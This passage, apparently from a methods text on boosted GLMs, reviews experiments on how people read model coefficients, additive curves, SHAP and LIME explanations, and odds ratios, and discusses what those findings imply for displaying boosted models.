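An analysis is easier to repeat when the fitted model is published. Pigot and colleagues put all 20 of their nomograms online, where anyone can enter a patient's values and see the points for each term. A hospital could test them on its own records.

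## Studies of people reading models and explanations

No published experiment appears to have tested how well readers use the displays of a boosted GLM, such as a nomogram or table of coefficients. The closest experiments used ordinary regressions or additive models, and a few compared these with SHAP or LIME. They measured whether people can predict what a model will do, whether they notice its errors, and how confident they feel. These outcomes are often confused, although a display can improve one and worsen another.

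### The same model with and without its coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two predictors or eight, and whether people could see its coefficients.

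In the first two experiments, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment was chosen so that the model's prediction would be far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom.

The table gives effects in standard deviations. The confidence figures are as published, and the others are converted from published test statistics, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

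| Measure | Comparison | Experiment 1 (998 people) | Experiment 2 (598 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Two visible coefficients against all other displays | 0.9 better | 1.0 better |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Two visible coefficients against a hidden model with eight predictors | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Correcting the overpriced apartment | Visible against hidden coefficients | 0.2 worse | 0.3 worse |
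| Confidence in the model | Two visible coefficients against a hidden model with eight predictors | 0.23 higher | 0.07 higher (not significant) |

Seeing two coefficients made it much easier for people to predict the model's output. It didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, though most would have done better to accept its prediction unchanged. People who saw the coefficients were also less likely to correct the model when it was badly wrong.

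Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the coefficients again corrected the error less than those who didn't, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The difference was not significant among those who were warned, or in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

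People who saw all eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group, including those who saw two coefficients or none, and their own price estimates were also the least accurate. This may be partly because the coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative, which looks wrong unless the reader remembers that bedrooms and bathrooms have their own coefficients.

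The researchers learned more from the coefficients than their participants did. They designed the trap by reading the equation and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. The experiments tested only people using a model on one case after another, which is a different job from auditing it at leisure.

### Logistic coefficients are harder

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested how well people read log-odds coefficients. They recruited 36 AI researchers and practitioners from their own employer, the bank JP Morgan.

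Each participant saw the intercept and two coefficients of a model, one set of inputs and the resulting probability. One input then changed. Participants had to say whether the probability would rise or fall, and by roughly how much: 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They did this in six scenarios, for a logistic regression and for a linearised version of the same model, without knowing what kind of model either was.

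Most people got the direction of the change right with both models, since it depends only on the signs, though they did slightly better with the linearised version (by 3 to 16 percentage points, 95% interval). For the size of the change, they did better with that version by 23 to 50 points. Few people can convert log-odds to probabilities by eye, and with the logistic model the most common answer about size was "don't know", followed by a wrong answer.

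The test put logistic regression at a disadvantage, because someone who knows the model is logistic can at least look up the formula. It shows that bare coefficients are a poor display even for professional modellers, but it doesn't measure how well readers understand a labelled odds ratio or a plot of probabilities.

The linearised version divides every logistic coefficient by about 5.2 and treats the result as a change in probability. For A in the six-step model, this gives 0.937 / 5.2 = 18 percentage points, while the original model gives 22 at an average value of B. The method also turns any probability below about 7% into 0 and any above about 93% into 1, so it is useless for a disease that affects 2% of people.

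### Additive curves compared with SHAP and LIME

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) made the most direct comparison between a readable model and a post-hoc explanation. The readable model was an additive one built from boosted trees, and the black box was LightGBM, explained with SHAP. Both predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, with accuracies of 0.907 and 0.904 respectively.

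The researchers first watched 11 data scientists, six using the additive model and five using SHAP. They had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned it. On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One reader of the additive model noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

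In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those using the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly than those using SHAP, felt more confident that they understood the plots, and reported less mental effort. The questions had definite answers, such as which predictor ranked third, so the higher scores reflect more accurate chart reading.

With either tool, far fewer participants understood what the chart meant. Only 1.9% of participants could accurately say what the score axis represented on the single-predictor plots, and nearly half got it entirely wrong.

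About half of the participants had unknowingly received charts with the predictor names rearranged so that the least important predictors appeared at the top. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than people with correct charts, and those with the additive model were more sceptical than those with SHAP. Yet few voiced suspicion, and the group was no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all survey participants thought the model was more or less ready to use.

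The comparison covers two packages, each with its own model and plot style, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the additive form. But since the two models were equally accurate, it is fair evidence for an analyst choosing between the packages.

Clinicians also read additive curves fairly well. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020), 12 clinicians judged true-or-false statements about eight curves from a clinical model. They got 83% right, against 50% for guessing, and were typically "certain" that they understood the curves. Hegselmann and colleagues add that understanding depended on how complicated the curve was, which is a reason to prefer smooth partial effects to jagged ones.

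#### Whether people follow the advice

Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, compared a linear regression with LIME. Eighty people estimated students' final grades, out of 20, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimates. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from their first estimate to the model's prediction that people moved, so 0 means they ignored the prediction and 1 means they adopted it.

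| Source of advice | Model's average error | Weight of advice | Average error of final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, with its effects displayed | 4.64 | 0.59 | 5.12 |
| Random forest, no explanation | 2.90 | 0.42 | 4.51 |
| Random forest with LIME | 2.90 | 0.56 | 3.70 |
| Random forest with three LIME examples | 2.90 | 0.55 | 3.93 |

People followed the regression about as much as the forest with LIME (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations), although they knew each model's average error and the regression's was 60% larger. Those using the regression therefore ended up with worse estimates. Showing people the regression or the forest with LIME raised the weight of advice by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with no explanation. That may overstate the benefit of explaining, because the researchers had told everyone in the forest groups that such models can be opaque.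 Each group also had only 20 people.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a much smaller effect. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and half of them first saw the curves of an additive model. Among those who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 64% did so with the curves and 60% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average errors were 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 4 bicycles in favour of not showing the curves to 19 in favour of showing them, so a modest benefit remains possible. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 2,000 people to reliably detect one this small.

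Letting people adjust the model's predictions mattered more than transparency. When they could change a prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they could only accept or reject its prediction. The participants saw the curves only once, before they began, and may not have studied them.

Such mixed results are typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag's meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants, describes earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting better decisions and others reporting harm or no effect.

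### Feeling confident

Explanations can raise people's confidence more easily than they improve performance, so confidence is a weak measure of whether an explanation helps. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) asked people to predict a text detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations. People did 13% worse after seeing LIME explanations, yet rated LIME more useful than the other two methods. SHAP gave the best results in the prediction task, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

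People can also misjudge their speed. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people scoring sleep recordings rated their confidence at 9.1 with transparent assistance and 7.8 with a black box, and found transparent predictions easier to check. One said that the work went much faster with transparent assistance, but it took about twice as long. Some of the extra time may have been useful, since participants also said that the explanations made them look again.

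Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six displays of biased models, including LIME and two kinds of SHAP plot. The better people understood a display, the less they tended to trust it, which is the right reaction when the model is biased.

Experts vary a lot in how they respond to SHAP plots. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart clinicians mostly liked them, though one admitted "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and several needed the axes explained first. Another approved because the top predictor was the one they would have guessed, which is a reasonable first check, but one that a wrong model can pass. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, some of the experts found the plots confusing, and one called them "too difficult for me".

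### Odds ratios read as risk ratios

People who publish odds ratios often misread them. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, cite a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology that found odds ratios interpreted as risk ratios in 26% of the studies. A later review of obesity research found the same mistake in 23% of studies. In the international survey *Understanding of Statistical Terms Routinely Used in Meta-Analyses*, researchers had to interpret plainly stated results, including odds ratios. They got 48% of the answers wrong, and only about one in ten got everything right.

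Reading an odds ratio as a relative risk can produce large errors. In a trial described in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a subsidy made people 1.45 times as likely to test for malaria. The odds ratio was 2.7, so the misreading turns a 45% increase into a 170% one. Printing the baseline risk beside the odds ratio is an easy safeguard. In an invented trial in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, 70% of patients survive on placebo and the odds ratio for the drug is 2.4. A reader who sees the 70% can tell that the drug does not make survival 2.4 times as likely, because that would put survival at 168%.

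Shrinkage in a boosted GLM can partly hide the mistake of reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio. The risk ratio for A in the data is 55% / 25% = 2.2. The six-step model's odds ratio is 2.55, so a reader who makes this mistake overestimates the risk ratio by only 16%, compared with 70% for the full fit's odds ratio of 3.73. The smaller error is luck and depends on where boosting stopped.

Probabilities are easier to read, but the wording still needs care. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study with the BBC, asked readers of a story how large the reduction was when a risk fell from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Both 53% (the relative reduction) and 10 percentage points (the absolute reduction) were plausible answers.

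### Which findings apply to boosted GLMs

A fitted boosted GLM is an ordinary regression equation, so the results on how people read coefficients should apply to anyone given only the equation. Readers will probably get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. The halved coefficients that mboost prints by default make errors about size worse.

The results on additive curves should apply just as well to boosted splines, since the display is the same.

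The number of predictors is a bigger worry. Eight coefficients were too many for the people estimating apartment prices, and boosted models tuned for prediction often have far more. Deselection probably helps readers more than any change to the display, though nobody has tested this.

Readers may also make mistakes specific to boosting, which the experiments did not test. They may take a coefficient of zero as proof that a predictor has no effect, or a shrunken odds ratio as an estimate of the full effect. Likelihood-based importance looks much like the ranked bars that Kaur and colleagues showed their participants, about half of whom misunderstood the score. Percentages that add up to 100 may be easier to understand, or they may only be easier to mistake for shares of the outcome's causes. No one has tested the selection record or coefficient paths, or any similar display, on readers.
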